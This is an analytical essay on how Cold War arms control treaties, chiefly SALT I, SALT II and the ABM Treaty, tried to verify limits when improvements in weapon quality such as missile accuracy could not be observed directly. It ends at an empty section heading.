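# Verifying arms control when permitted weapon improvements are hard to observe

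## Counting weapons and judging their quality

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. During the second half of the Cold War, it dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on the missiles, submarines and bombers with which each could strike the other's homeland. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the SALT I agreements in 1972 and the SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979 but the US Senate never ratified. Neither government trusted the other, so each needed a way to check whether the other was complying.

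The ceilings applied mostly to things that a rival could see and count, but much of what makes a weapon dangerous is hard to observe. For example, satellites could photograph the underground concrete silos that held the Soviet SS-19, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and analysts could count them. The photographs did not show how close to their targets the missile's warheads would land. An agreement that caps the number of silos may leave the owner free to make every missile inside them more accurate, and the other side must then estimate an improvement that it cannot see.

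### Monitoring and verification

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting information on what another state does, with or without its cooperation. Verification is judging from that information whether the state is complying with a particular agreement. For example, photographing SS-19 silos is monitoring, while concluding that the Soviet Union has stayed within the 820 launchers that SALT II allowed for ICBMs of this class is verification, which requires interpreting the treaty and deciding how to treat doubtful evidence. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* calls this judgement "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the work into more steps, from gathering data through processing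 and analysis to evaluation, and finds more room for political judgement at each one.

In *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (October 1979), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rated how confidently US agencies could observe what the treaty limited, and described monitoring as "only the first step". A White House statement of 5 October, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), used those findings to support its own conclusion that the treaty was "adequately verifiable".

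Most of the monitoring relied on what the treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts, used without the other side's cooperation. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), by Robert Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, traced the phrase to the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s. It added that Soviet negotiators had supplied the word "technical" and that neither government had ever officially discussed what it covered. The United States pressed for on-site inspection until 1970, when it received a final refusal from the Soviet Union, which had long argued that inspection was an excuse for espionage. Extensive inspection in both countries came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so during the SALT years American officials had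 to study the SS-19 from a distance.

### From the silo to the warhead

The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) gave an optimistic account of what monitoring could reveal. Thomas Milburn, a professor of psychology and public policy, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral candidate in political science, wrote the short paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University. It reported that the newest American satellites could approach a resolution of six inches to a foot from 100 miles up. Such satellites were well suited to verifying limits on the number of weapons, because analysts could watch for new silos, follow missiles on their way to a deployment site, and count submarines in yards where the Soviet Union built them in the open.

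Milburn and Watman turned to flight tests to judge a missile's qualities. Radars in Turkey and Alaska could follow a test missile's path, and ships near the impact area could observe the warheads as they came down. Analysts could learn more from telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test, such as its fuel flow, thrust, vibration and guidance system behaviour. A foreign listening post can record these data too. The fuel flow helps analysts work out the missile's range and its throw-weight, which is the weight it can send toward its target, including the warheads and the stage that releases them.

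Warheads were harder to count. One version of the SS-19 carried six multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads on a single missile that are each aimed at their own target. Perry judged that national technical means had no ability to tell a missile with MIRVs from a similar missile with a single warhead. SALT II's negotiators addressed this with a counting rule based on tests.

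Accuracy is even harder to judge. The usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads fall. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) uses a stricter definition, centring the circle on the average point of impact, because a systematic error can shift the whole pattern to one side of the target. The errors behind a CEP come from imperfect gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the missile, and from winds and uneven burning of the nose cone as the warhead re-enters the air. Satellite cameras cannot detect any of these. Accuracy hardly matters in an attack on a city, but it decides the outcome of an attack on a silo. A half-megaton warhead, roughly the SS-19's, had to explode within about 300 metres to destroy an American Minuteman missile in its silo.

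Halving a missile's CEP increases its effectiveness against a hardened target about as much as raising its warhead's explosive yield eightfold. In Bunn and Tsipis's model of two warheads fired at each silo, a CEP 10 percent larger than expected cuts the chance of destruction from 72 to 66 percent, and losing a quarter of the yield has the same effect. These figures fit the rule, since 1.1 cubed and 1/0.75 are both about 1.33.

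A qualitative improvement, such as better guidance, makes each weapon more capable without changing how many there are. It is permitted if an agreement does not forbid it. The Soviet SS-19 missile underwent a permitted improvement of this kind. Bunn and Tsipis recount that the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system for it in the autumn of 1977. This improvement did not require any change in the number of Soviet silos. American planners already feared that Soviet MIRVs, once accurate enough, could destroy most American missiles in their silos, and the tests seemed to support that fear.

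Informed people disagreed about how well outsiders could track such improvements. In the Mershon Center paper, Milburn and Watman were confident that a significant gain in accuracy must come with structural changes to the missile, which sensors would pick up in tests, and so "important CEP improvements can be detected". Perry thought that a state could design its tests to hide accuracy and throw-weight, and he noted that a missile's visible size reveals little about its guidance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had access to the classified record, took a position between theirs. It found that the United States could monitor most counting rules with high or high-moderate confidence. It called monitoring qualitative limits "a far more difficult task", but found that the United States could still monitor most of them with high to moderate confidence.

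The committee's verdict deserves the most weight, but it concerns the qualities that SALT II limited, which did not include CEP. Even if Milburn and Watman were right, detecting that a missile has become more accurate does not establish its CEP. Even the missile's owner, who has more data than a foreign observer, does not know it exactly. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the United States usually put a new ICBM through only 25 to 30 flight tests in the first stages of deployment, over ranges where the weather and local gravity differ from those of a wartime path. They regarded a 10 percent error in the resulting CEP as a conservative allowance.

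### What a treaty leaves to intelligence

A government that had to know everything about the SS-19 before signing a treaty would never sign one. In the Mershon Center paper, Milburn and Watman argued that verification need cover only those qualities of the other side's forces that the agreement names, a principle they called relevance. Verification therefore requires less precision and less confidence than military intelligence does. SALT II counted the SS-19's launchers, capped its warheads at six and restricted changes to its throw-weight, so an American official verifying the treaty had to know about those three things but not about the missile's CEP.

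The principle was theirs and not official doctrine, but others reached the same conclusion. Perry had warned two years earlier that an agreement controls only the weapons and activities its text explicitly defines, and that under SALT I either side could improve the quality of its arms within the limits. The Congressional Research Service likewise distinguishes the discrete facts a treaty calls for from the general knowledge an intelligence agency wants.

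Milburn and Watman had in mind a dispute over the loss, early in 1979, of two listening posts in Iran that the United States had used to follow Soviet missile tests. Senator John Glenn, who generally favoured SALT, told Carter that the loss worried him, as Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported. Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied to such fears that no significant violation could escape detection. Under the principle of relevance, a government need not measure what a treaty omits. This made the loss seem less serious, since much of what the posts had collected bore on no treaty provision. But the New York Times reported Brown's view that the country would need about a year to regain an adequate ability to verify, and that the main difficulty lay in defining the characteristics of new or modified Soviet missiles. SALT II restricted some of those characteristics,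 and the principle does not help when a treaty covers a quality that is hard to measure.

Verification therefore covers only what the treaty names, and the rest is left to intelligence. Both use the same satellites and radars, which the Congressional Research Service observes the two countries would run with or without a treaty. But SALT II banned hiding telemetry only when doing so would impede verification of the treaty, so either side could still encode data that bore only on permitted qualities. A government can also do little when it finds that a permitted improvement has gone further than it expected. Under SALT, either side could use the Standing Consultative Commission to question the other about a suspected breach. A more accurate SS-19 breached nothing, so the United States could not demand an explanation and could only adjust its own forces in response.

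SALT II helped intelligence gathering somewhat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have concealed its forces freely.

### How much verification is enough

No method catches every violation, so experts avoid the absolute term "verifiability" and instead discuss how adequate verification is, on a scale of confidence from high to very low (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. Milburn and Watman added that the chance of timely discovery must be high enough to deter the other side from trying. The Reagan administration later asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch militarily insignificant violations, arguing that a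 rival seen to cheat at will does political harm. In Senate testimony, the "adequate" and "effective" standards were much alike.

The standard works best for large programmes that take years. Milburn and Watman divided the life of a new weapon into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and assumed that the United States had an even chance of noticing each of the last four. The chance of missing all four is then one half to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. This calculation treats the stages as independent, which probably understates the chance of missing all four, since a state that has learned to hide production has probably learned something about hiding deployment. Still, the argument is sound in outline, and a new missile force is hard to build in secret.

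A count of extra missiles is not enough to show whether a violation is "significant". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that its grades of confidence measured the uncertainty of the monitoring and implied nothing about the military importance of that uncertainty, so someone else had to judge the importance. Milburn and Watman cautiously guessed that the Soviet Union might deploy 100 extra ICBMs of an existing type without detection. Suppose that these were SS-19s, with 600 warheads between them. At the CEP of 250 metres that Bunn and Tsipis give for the missile, a warhead that works has a 63 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, so 600 of them, sent one to a silo, would destroy about 380 of the 1,000 silos. If the true CEP were 500 metres, the chance would drop to about 22 percent, on the standard formula for such attacks, and the warheads would destroy about 130 silos.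 Whether the same violation is tolerable therefore depends on the missile's CEP, which no provision of the treaty required anyone to know.

Silo hardness is another such number. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) describes a moderately accurate missile that threatens a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. Hardening the silo to 2,000 pounds per square inch would probably remove the threat from that missile.

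Quality can also change the military significance of an accurate count. In SALT I, the United States let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines than it kept for itself, partly because geography put the Soviet submarines at a disadvantage. A new Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-8, then turned out to have a longer range than American analysts had expected. This reduced the disadvantage, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted, even though neither side had exceeded a limit.

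Writing limits on quality into the treaty sometimes solves the problem, but compliance can then be hard to verify. SALT II forbade certain changes of more than 5 percent in a missile's throw-weight, and SIPRI suggests that existing techniques might establish a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence. A government that acts on such evidence will raise many false alarms, but it will miss real violations if it waits for better evidence.

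### The kinds of evidence

The division of labour works only as well as intelligence does its part, and several kinds of evidence bear on that. Treaty texts show what negotiators chose to name and what they left unrestricted, but not why they made those choices or whether anyone complied. Formal models can show what rational states would do if they could not see each other's progress clearly, or if the monitoring that proved compliance also revealed military secrets. They cannot establish whether real governments behave that way.

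Only the historical record can show how large the errors are. Historians can now compare some Cold War estimates of Soviet weapons with what was later revealed. For underground nuclear tests, the American and Soviet governments also ran a joint experiment that let seismologists check their methods against explosions of known size. Such cases are few, and they are the closest thing to a direct test of intelligence on hidden qualities.

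Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a newer form of the same difficulty. Proposals to limit it would mostly count chips and computing, but better methods get more capability from the same machines. Statistical studies can estimate how fast these gains come, at least for published models. Tests of a model show what it did under test conditions, which may be less than it can do. The proposals for verifying limits on AI describe what their designers believe a state could measure, but no government has yet tried most of them.

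## Treaties that counted ships and launchers

Between the world wars, the great naval powers limited their largest warships by treaty but sent no inspectors to check compliance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London treaties that followed restricted the size of each large warship, the calibre of its guns and the total tonnage of each fleet. Britain and the United States also held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength (Maurer, 2018, *The Purposes of Arms Control*).

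These treaties did more than count ships, because tonnage and gun calibre are measures of quality as well as size. But they limited only the qualities visible from outside a ship. They did not limit how well a crew could aim its guns, and Japan developed some weapons in these years that foreign navies did not notice.

### What the Admiralty thought it could see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) collects the reasons officials gave for doing without inspectors. Battleships were enormous, and shipyards took years to build them, usually in the open. Spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it was ready to fight, which left rival navies time to respond. According to a 1921 British document, the Admiralty would soon hear about any new battleship or submarine from one source or another. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that the number of ships and the size of their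 guns did not need inspection because "there can be no real doubt as to the facts".

Tonnage was harder to verify, since a spy could not tell whether a ship was slightly over its limit. The Admiralty accepted this because a "large excess would be readily detected" and a small one would matter little. American officials used much the same reasoning in the 1970s when they called a treaty adequately verifiable. The reasoning depends on the assumption that a violation too small to notice is also too small to matter. That assumption is fairly safe for tonnage, because a slightly heavier ship is only slightly stronger, but it fails for a quality like the accuracy of the SS-19.

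The Admiralty had its own reasons to call inspection unnecessary. The same 1932 memorandum warned that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had fallen. But the French, who wanted inspection for other weapons, also thought it hard to start building a warship in secret, and the Americans thought large warships were easy to count and difficult to hide. Because three governments with different interests agreed that warships were hard to conceal, the British argument was probably more than an excuse.

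### Aircraft and armies

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to the difficulty of telling military strength from civilian. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and British officials noted that France could draft trained mechanics from civilian trades into its air force whenever it mobilised. Aerial photographs might give a good estimate of the aircraft a rival had in service, but they showed little about its reserves or how many more it could build in wartime.

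Inspectors could have narrowed the gap. After the First World War, the Allies closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and part of the task was to distinguish civil from military aviation. British and French officials believed the supervision worked, and France wanted similar inspection in any general agreement on land or air forces.

Britain refused inspection. It had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, but lacked the forces to make the guarantee convincing. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors reported this weakness, France would learn that the guarantee was worth little. American officials likewise feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off, because monitoring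 that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the monitored state. Coe and Vaynman also model it formally.

Their explanation fits the British files well, but it accounts better for which limits were possible than for why anyone wanted them. Maurer argues that states often use arms control to gain an advantage, and cites the naval ratio imposed on Japan as one example. Battleships were easy to monitor, which made a limit on them practicable, and the ratio gave Britain and the United States a reason to want one. The powers then spent less on large warships for over a decade, although other kinds of arming continued. Political changes in Germany and Japan eventually led those countries to abandon the treaties.

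### Why SALT I counted launchers

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that dealt with offensive missiles. According to the official history of the Department of Defense, the agreement limited the United States to 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union to 1,618. It also capped the number of missile submarines and their launch tubes, while a separate treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles.

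The negotiators could have counted launchers, missiles or warheads. They chose launchers partly because of what each side could monitor, according to *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study of verification written for Congress. Missiles were difficult to count because analysts could detect raw materials entering a factory, or a change in its working shifts, but couldn't tell what it produced until they saw the product leave. Analysts could use satellites to count silos, but not the warheads inside them.

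Coe and Vaynman give satellites most of the credit for SALT I. They compare it with failed talks on a similar freeze in 1964, and argue that better satellite surveillance in the years between made an agreement without inspectors possible. But the balance of forces had also changed. In mid-1964 the Soviet Union had 190 ICBMs and the United States had 834, according to Potter's *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (1977). A freeze then would have locked the Soviet Union into severe inferiority. By mid-1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBMs and the United States had 1,054. Satellites were probably necessary for the agreement, but the comparison cannot show that they were the reason the Soviet Union changed its mind.

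Nixon's officials took monitoring seriously. In July 1969, before the talks opened, they created a Verification Panel within the National Security Council to judge whether the United States could monitor Soviet activity under an agreement. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII* documents the panel's first meetings.

A launcher ceiling also suited American plans. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967 and did not intend to build more. The Soviet Union had 858 in mid-1968 and 1,513 three years later. American briefing notes from the month of the signing, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), concede that the United States had "no ongoing program but MIRV". A freeze on launchers would therefore stop the Soviet programme that worried Washington without affecting the American one.

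SALT I did not limit warheads per missile or accuracy, and the United States led in both. The Department of Defense history explains the higher Soviet ceilings as compensation for this lead. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, a White House official, tried to reassure Ronald Reagan about the unequal numbers. He wrote that the 1,710 American missiles on land and at sea carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) points out that this advantage would last only until the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs.

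### The MIRV ban that was not agreed

The main objection to MIRVs had already appeared in a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. It rested on the exchange ratio, the number of enemy missiles an attacker destroys for each missile it fires. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo and destroys 72 percent of the silos, the figure in Bunn and Tsipis's model. With one warhead per missile, it uses two missiles on every silo and destroys about 0.36 of a silo per missile fired, so it uses up its own force faster than its rival's. With six warheads per missile, as on the Soviet SS-19, each missile covers three silos and destroys about 2.2 of them. Each side then gains by firing first, which gives both a reason to hurry in a crisis.

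People who wanted to ban MIRVs also believed that time was short. Herbert Scoville, a former senior official at the Central Intelligence Agency, explained why to a Senate subcommittee in 1970. A state could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the missile's outward shape. An inspector checking a deployed missile would have to look inside its nose or X-ray it at close range, and arrive before anyone could switch the warheads. Scoville doubted that either government would allow this.

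Flight tests were easier to observe, because the warheads had to separate in view of foreign radars and ships. A new missile also needed many tests. Lowenthal reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told the Senate a weapon required 20 to 30 before its owner could consider it reliable. A state might conceal the purpose of one test, but it could hardly conceal a whole series. If both sides stopped testing before they had a reliable MIRV, neither could deploy one with much confidence, and nobody would need to look inside a silo. The argument is good, but a test ban had to come before either side finished testing, because that side could then deploy the weapon without showing it again. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968 and deployed the first in mid-1970.

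Parts of the American government wanted to act before then. In the summer of 1969 Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pressed the case for a ban in the National Security Council. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", a phrase Kieninger took for his title. In March 1970 a State Department official, Spiers (1970), wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. He wanted the American delegation to keep the option open at the coming talks in Vienna and find out what the Soviet Union would accept, but he did not ask for an immediate decision.

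The two governments then failed to agree on a MIRV ban. The United States proposed banning their testing and deployment, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed banning their production and deployment, without inspection. *Special SALT BriefNotes* blames the Soviet Union for the failure, on the grounds that the Americans had chosen the activities that were easiest to verify and the Soviets had left out the inspection that their own proposal needed.

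That account is accurate about production, which satellites could not monitor, but it was part of a defense of the agreement that Nixon had just signed. The American offer required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had always refused and which a test ban did not obviously require. An American advisory committee made this point after the Soviet delegation renewed its proposal in Helsinki. The committee recommended adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet terms, and its studies indicated that the United States could adequately monitor compliance. According to the memorandum describing this advice, which the National Security Archive has published, the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection.

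Each offer also favoured the side that made it. The United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so a test ban would have preserved the American lead. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers continue testing while halting American production. The White House did not much want a ban either. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment by the end of 1970, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Nixon told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in August 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". Verification was difficult, but it probably did not decide the outcome of the talks, since the American government never offered a test ban by itself, the version that could be monitored from outside.

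### Potter's case for a late ban

By the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had both deployed MIRVs, and critics and supporters of the American position at SALT I mostly agreed that it was too late to ban them. William Potter, a researcher at Stanford University, called this belief a myth at a conference in February 1977. Armed forces regularly take missiles from service and fire them to check that they still work as parts age and faults develop. Potter proposed banning these firings for land-based missiles with MIRVs, along with any tests of improved versions. He argued that commanders would gradually lose confidence in the missiles and want to replace them with single-warhead missiles, which they could still test.

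Potter drew his evidence from congressional testimony. The US Air Force had averaged 43 ICBM launches a year since 1961, and it told the Senate that cutting this to between five and ten would lower its confidence in the missiles' reliability and accuracy. By October 1975 it had completed 38 routine operational launches of the Minuteman III, the American missile with MIRVs, and some had failed. A technical expert told him that the United States would need at least 40 to 50 tests to recover its ability to attack silos once a ban had eroded it, so a government that broke the agreement could not quickly regain that ability.

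The proposal shifted verification to missile tests, which national technical means could monitor well. A foreign radar could observe whether a missile released several warheads. But a MIRV test with the warheads kept close together might look the same as a test of multiple re-entry vehicles (MRVs), which separate but cannot be aimed at different targets. Potter suggested banning MRV tests too, or requiring each side to announce its tests and fly them along agreed paths, where cameras were more likely to record the release. Banning MRV tests would have restricted the Soviet Union more, since about 340 of its ICBMs carried MRVs in 1976.

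Potter showed that a state could verify a ban on tests after deployment, but not that it could verify the disappearance of the weapons. The ban would work by reducing the confidence of the other side's generals in their missiles, and that confidence is even harder to observe than a warhead. He acknowledged that it is subjective and that nobody could predict how fast it would decline. A government that meant only to threaten cities, and so did not need much accuracy, would have little reason to give up an untested MIRV. His numbers also left little room for a limit short of a total ban. The Air Force planned only seven routine Minuteman III launches a year, so a limit of five would hardly have affected them, although Potter thought it would deter tests of improvements. He preferred a total ban if the aim was to dismantle the missiles.

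Potter exempted missiles on submarines, partly because submarines were hard to attack and so made a first strike less attractive, and partly because the navies would otherwise resist. But improvements tested at sea might then be used in missiles on land. He expected bureaucratic opposition to be the greatest obstacle. The superpowers went on testing, and SALT II used the visibility of flight tests only for its counting rule.

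### Did the limits push effort into quality?

Smith's warning implies that a treaty that stops rivals from adding weapons will cause them to put the effort into making each weapon more capable. Soviet figures in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) allow a rough test of this claim. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, took them from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. The table below shows the number of missiles of each type multiplied by the number of warheads each carried. It leaves out older ICBMs, so its 1972 total is lower than the one in Potter's paper.

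| Year | Soviet ICBM launchers | Warheads on them (approx.) | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,293 | 1,293 | 1.0 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | 3,160 | 2.2 |
| 1984 | 1,398 | 6,450 | 4.6 |
| 1990 | 1,398 | 6,460 | 4.6 |

Between 1976 and 1990, the number of Soviet launchers hardly changed, while the Soviet Union added about 3,300 warheads. This figure counts an MRV missile as three warheads, although all three fall around one target. Counting it as one makes the increase larger, with the total rising from about 2,480 to 6,300. By either count, nearly all of the growth was in warheads, which SALT I had not limited.

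Smith had predicted this, and American leaders expected something similar. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. Kieninger concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race and that Nixon and Kissinger had misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974.

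The dates are evidence against the stronger form of the claim. Soviet engineers began work on the SS-18 in 1969 and on the SS-17 and SS-19 in 1970, so all three missiles with MIRVs were in development before Nixon and Brezhnev signed any agreement. The American programme was older still. Podvig traces the Soviet decisions to an internal dispute of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which participants called the "small civil war". The dispute led to a force of missiles with several warheads in hardened silos, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. The Soviet Union chose three separate missiles mainly to satisfy the competing design bureaus and to save money on converting silos.

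Soviet planners in that period wanted 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and meant to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. The figures in the table closely match this plan, with 6,450 warheads in 1984 and 6,460 in 1990. If SALT I had diverted much extra effort into warheads, the Soviet Union should have exceeded the plan, but it did not. Podvig argues that internal factors also limited the size of the programme, and that arms control was not necessarily the constraint.

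This argument has a gap, because a planner who expected a ceiling on launchers could have begun putting more warheads on each missile before the ceiling existed. The SALT talks opened in November 1969, and the internal dispute continued into the early 1970s. Podvig's documents do not point to such a motive, but the dates alone do not rule it out.

The treaty record cannot settle the matter either. It shows what the two governments limited and the reasons their officials gave, which are unusually well documented on the American side, but not what force the Soviet Union would have built without SALT I. With no ceiling, the Soviet Union might have built more silos, put MIRVs in those as well, and ended up with more warheads than it did. The agreement could therefore have shifted Soviet effort toward MIRVs and still have reduced the total number of warheads.

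Negotiators tend to leave unrestricted the weapons their own governments most want to build. Nixon kept MIRVs out of SALT I because he already had a MIRV programme and did not want to stop it. Such weapons will usually multiply after the signing whether or not the treaty diverts effort into them, so their growth is weak evidence of diversion.

The nearest thing to a comparison is the United States before 1972. It held its ICBM force at 1,054 launchers from 1967, five years before any treaty required it to. It still turned to MIRVs, because they were a cheap way to add firepower and could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. By the mid-1970s those launchers held about 2,200 warheads, roughly twice as many as before. SALT I may have strengthened the incentive to add warheads instead of launchers, but the United States had turned to doing so without it.

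## Treaty rules that reach quality through visible tests

Engineers can design a better missile without any foreign government noticing, but a military won't rely on it until it has been flight-tested. From 1972 onwards, American and Soviet negotiators used this fact to limit some qualities they could not observe directly. They wrote rules about features that radar or satellites could detect, such as how many warheads a missile released in a test, and treated these as measures of the hidden qualities. Such a rule works only if the visible feature closely tracks the hidden quality and both governments can measure the feature well enough to agree on whether a breach has occurred.

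### Where "development" began

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, restricted defences against long-range missiles. Under Article V, reprinted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the purpose was to reduce the pressure of technological change on the strategic balance. The rules were looser for fixed defences on land, which PBS notes each side could test without limit at agreed ranges.

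The word "develop" caused the difficulty. A laser weapon starts as calculations, becomes a laboratory experiment, and only much later goes outdoors as a prototype. Senator Henry Jackson pressed officials on the limits of the ban at the 1972 hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, answered that the ban began with field tests of a prototype or a breadboard model, a rough working version built to try out a design. He added that both delegations understood it this way, and that an important reason was that national technical means would have trouble monitoring work inside a laboratory.

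Satellites can observe a test range and radars can track a target missile, but neither can detect a laboratory experiment. If the ban had covered laboratories, American officials could have checked whether their own scientists were complying, but not whether Soviet scientists were. But because the ban started at field tests, either side could lawfully develop a new weapon unseen until it was almost ready for field testing. This shortened the time that side would need for a breakout, a fast or secret move beyond an agreed limit before the other side can respond.

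The United States also had reasons other than verification for leaving some work unrestricted. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) describes secret instructions given to the American delegation in August 1971. The negotiators were to seek a ban on testing new kinds of mobile defence but allow tests of new fixed ones, such as land-based lasers, which then looked promising. They were also to avoid drawing attention to the loophole.

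In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", even in space. Reagan wanted such weapons for his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Under this broad interpretation, Article V covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972: interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Harbour compared the claim with the text, the later conduct of both sides and the declassified negotiating record, and found little support for it. The best evidence against it is that in September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Victor Karpov agreed that his wording covered "any type of present or future components". Soviet delegates continued to object to limits on future systems that autumn. Harbour attributes this to the two sides' unresolved disagreement over fixed lasers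 and to Soviet worries about their defences against aircraft.

Senator Sam Nunn studied the Senate's debates and also rejected the administration's broad interpretation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. The administration continued to defend that interpretation but kept its tests within the strict one, and Congress refused to fund any tests that went further.

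Both camps agreed throughout that laboratory research was unrestricted. The exact point where research ended was less firmly established, because it rested on testimony. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* cites other testimony suggesting that a side could develop a system right up to deployment.

It is hard to say how much the rule slowed anyone down. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a later Heritage article, says the bans on mobile and space-based testing severely hampered SDI. Neither superpower fully tested an exotic weapon in space while the treaty was in force, but Harbour concedes that this is weak evidence of restraint because the technical obstacles were great.

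The treaty also limited what radars could do by restricting where they could be built. A large early-warning radar can also guide interceptors, and radars built for these two purposes look much alike. Each side therefore had to place new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty. This was the rule's clearest success, because anyone with a satellite photograph and a map could check compliance.

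In the 1990s negotiators used a visible measure, the speed of test targets, to separate permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted defences against long-range ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that neither side could test the permitted defences against targets with ranges above 3,500 kilometres or speeds above 5 kilometres per second. ICBM warheads arrive faster than that, so a country could not be confident that an interceptor tested only against slower targets would stop them. However, the agreements let each country judge for itself whether its fastest interceptors complied with the ABM Treaty. The agreements never came into force, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

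### Counting warheads by tests

SALT II used flight tests to determine which missiles counted as MIRVed. A missile counted if its type had ever flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if it had also flown with one. All launchers of the corresponding type then counted as well. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-19 with one warhead and with six, so every SS-19 launcher counted equally toward the ceiling of 820, and nobody had to inspect the missiles to see how many warheads they carried. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* contains the full text with its agreed interpretations.

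Some silos around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine held MIRVed missiles, and others held an older missile without MIRVs. Satellites could not reliably tell the silos apart, so the treaty counted them all as MIRV launchers.

Tests also fixed the maximum number of warheads each type of missile could carry. No existing type of ICBM could be flight-tested or deployed with more warheads than it had carried in tests before May 1979, six for the SS-19 and ten for the larger SS-18. Testers could still rehearse the release of an eleventh warhead by having an SS-18 make the aiming manoeuvre without dropping anything, so the negotiators counted every such manoeuvre as a warhead. Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists noted in Bennett and Kupperman's *The Battle Over Verification* (1979) that several SS-18 tests had included these "blank shots". He argued that American radar in Turkey and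 intercepted telemetry could detect them.

These rules suited the problem well, but they counted the warheads a missile could carry, which might be more than it did carry. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. In SALT II, it promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The Soviet Union could use its sensors to check the promise about tests, but it had to trust the United States about the number of warheads on missiles in silos.

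Charles Kupperman, a defence analyst at the Committee on the Present Danger, took the opposite view to Bennett. He complained that SALT II did not limit how many missiles and warheads a state could build and store. He also warned that Soviet engineers could fit parts from the next generation of missiles into those already deployed. The treaty addressed this risk by defining how much a missile could change.

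### The 5 percent rule and the SS-25

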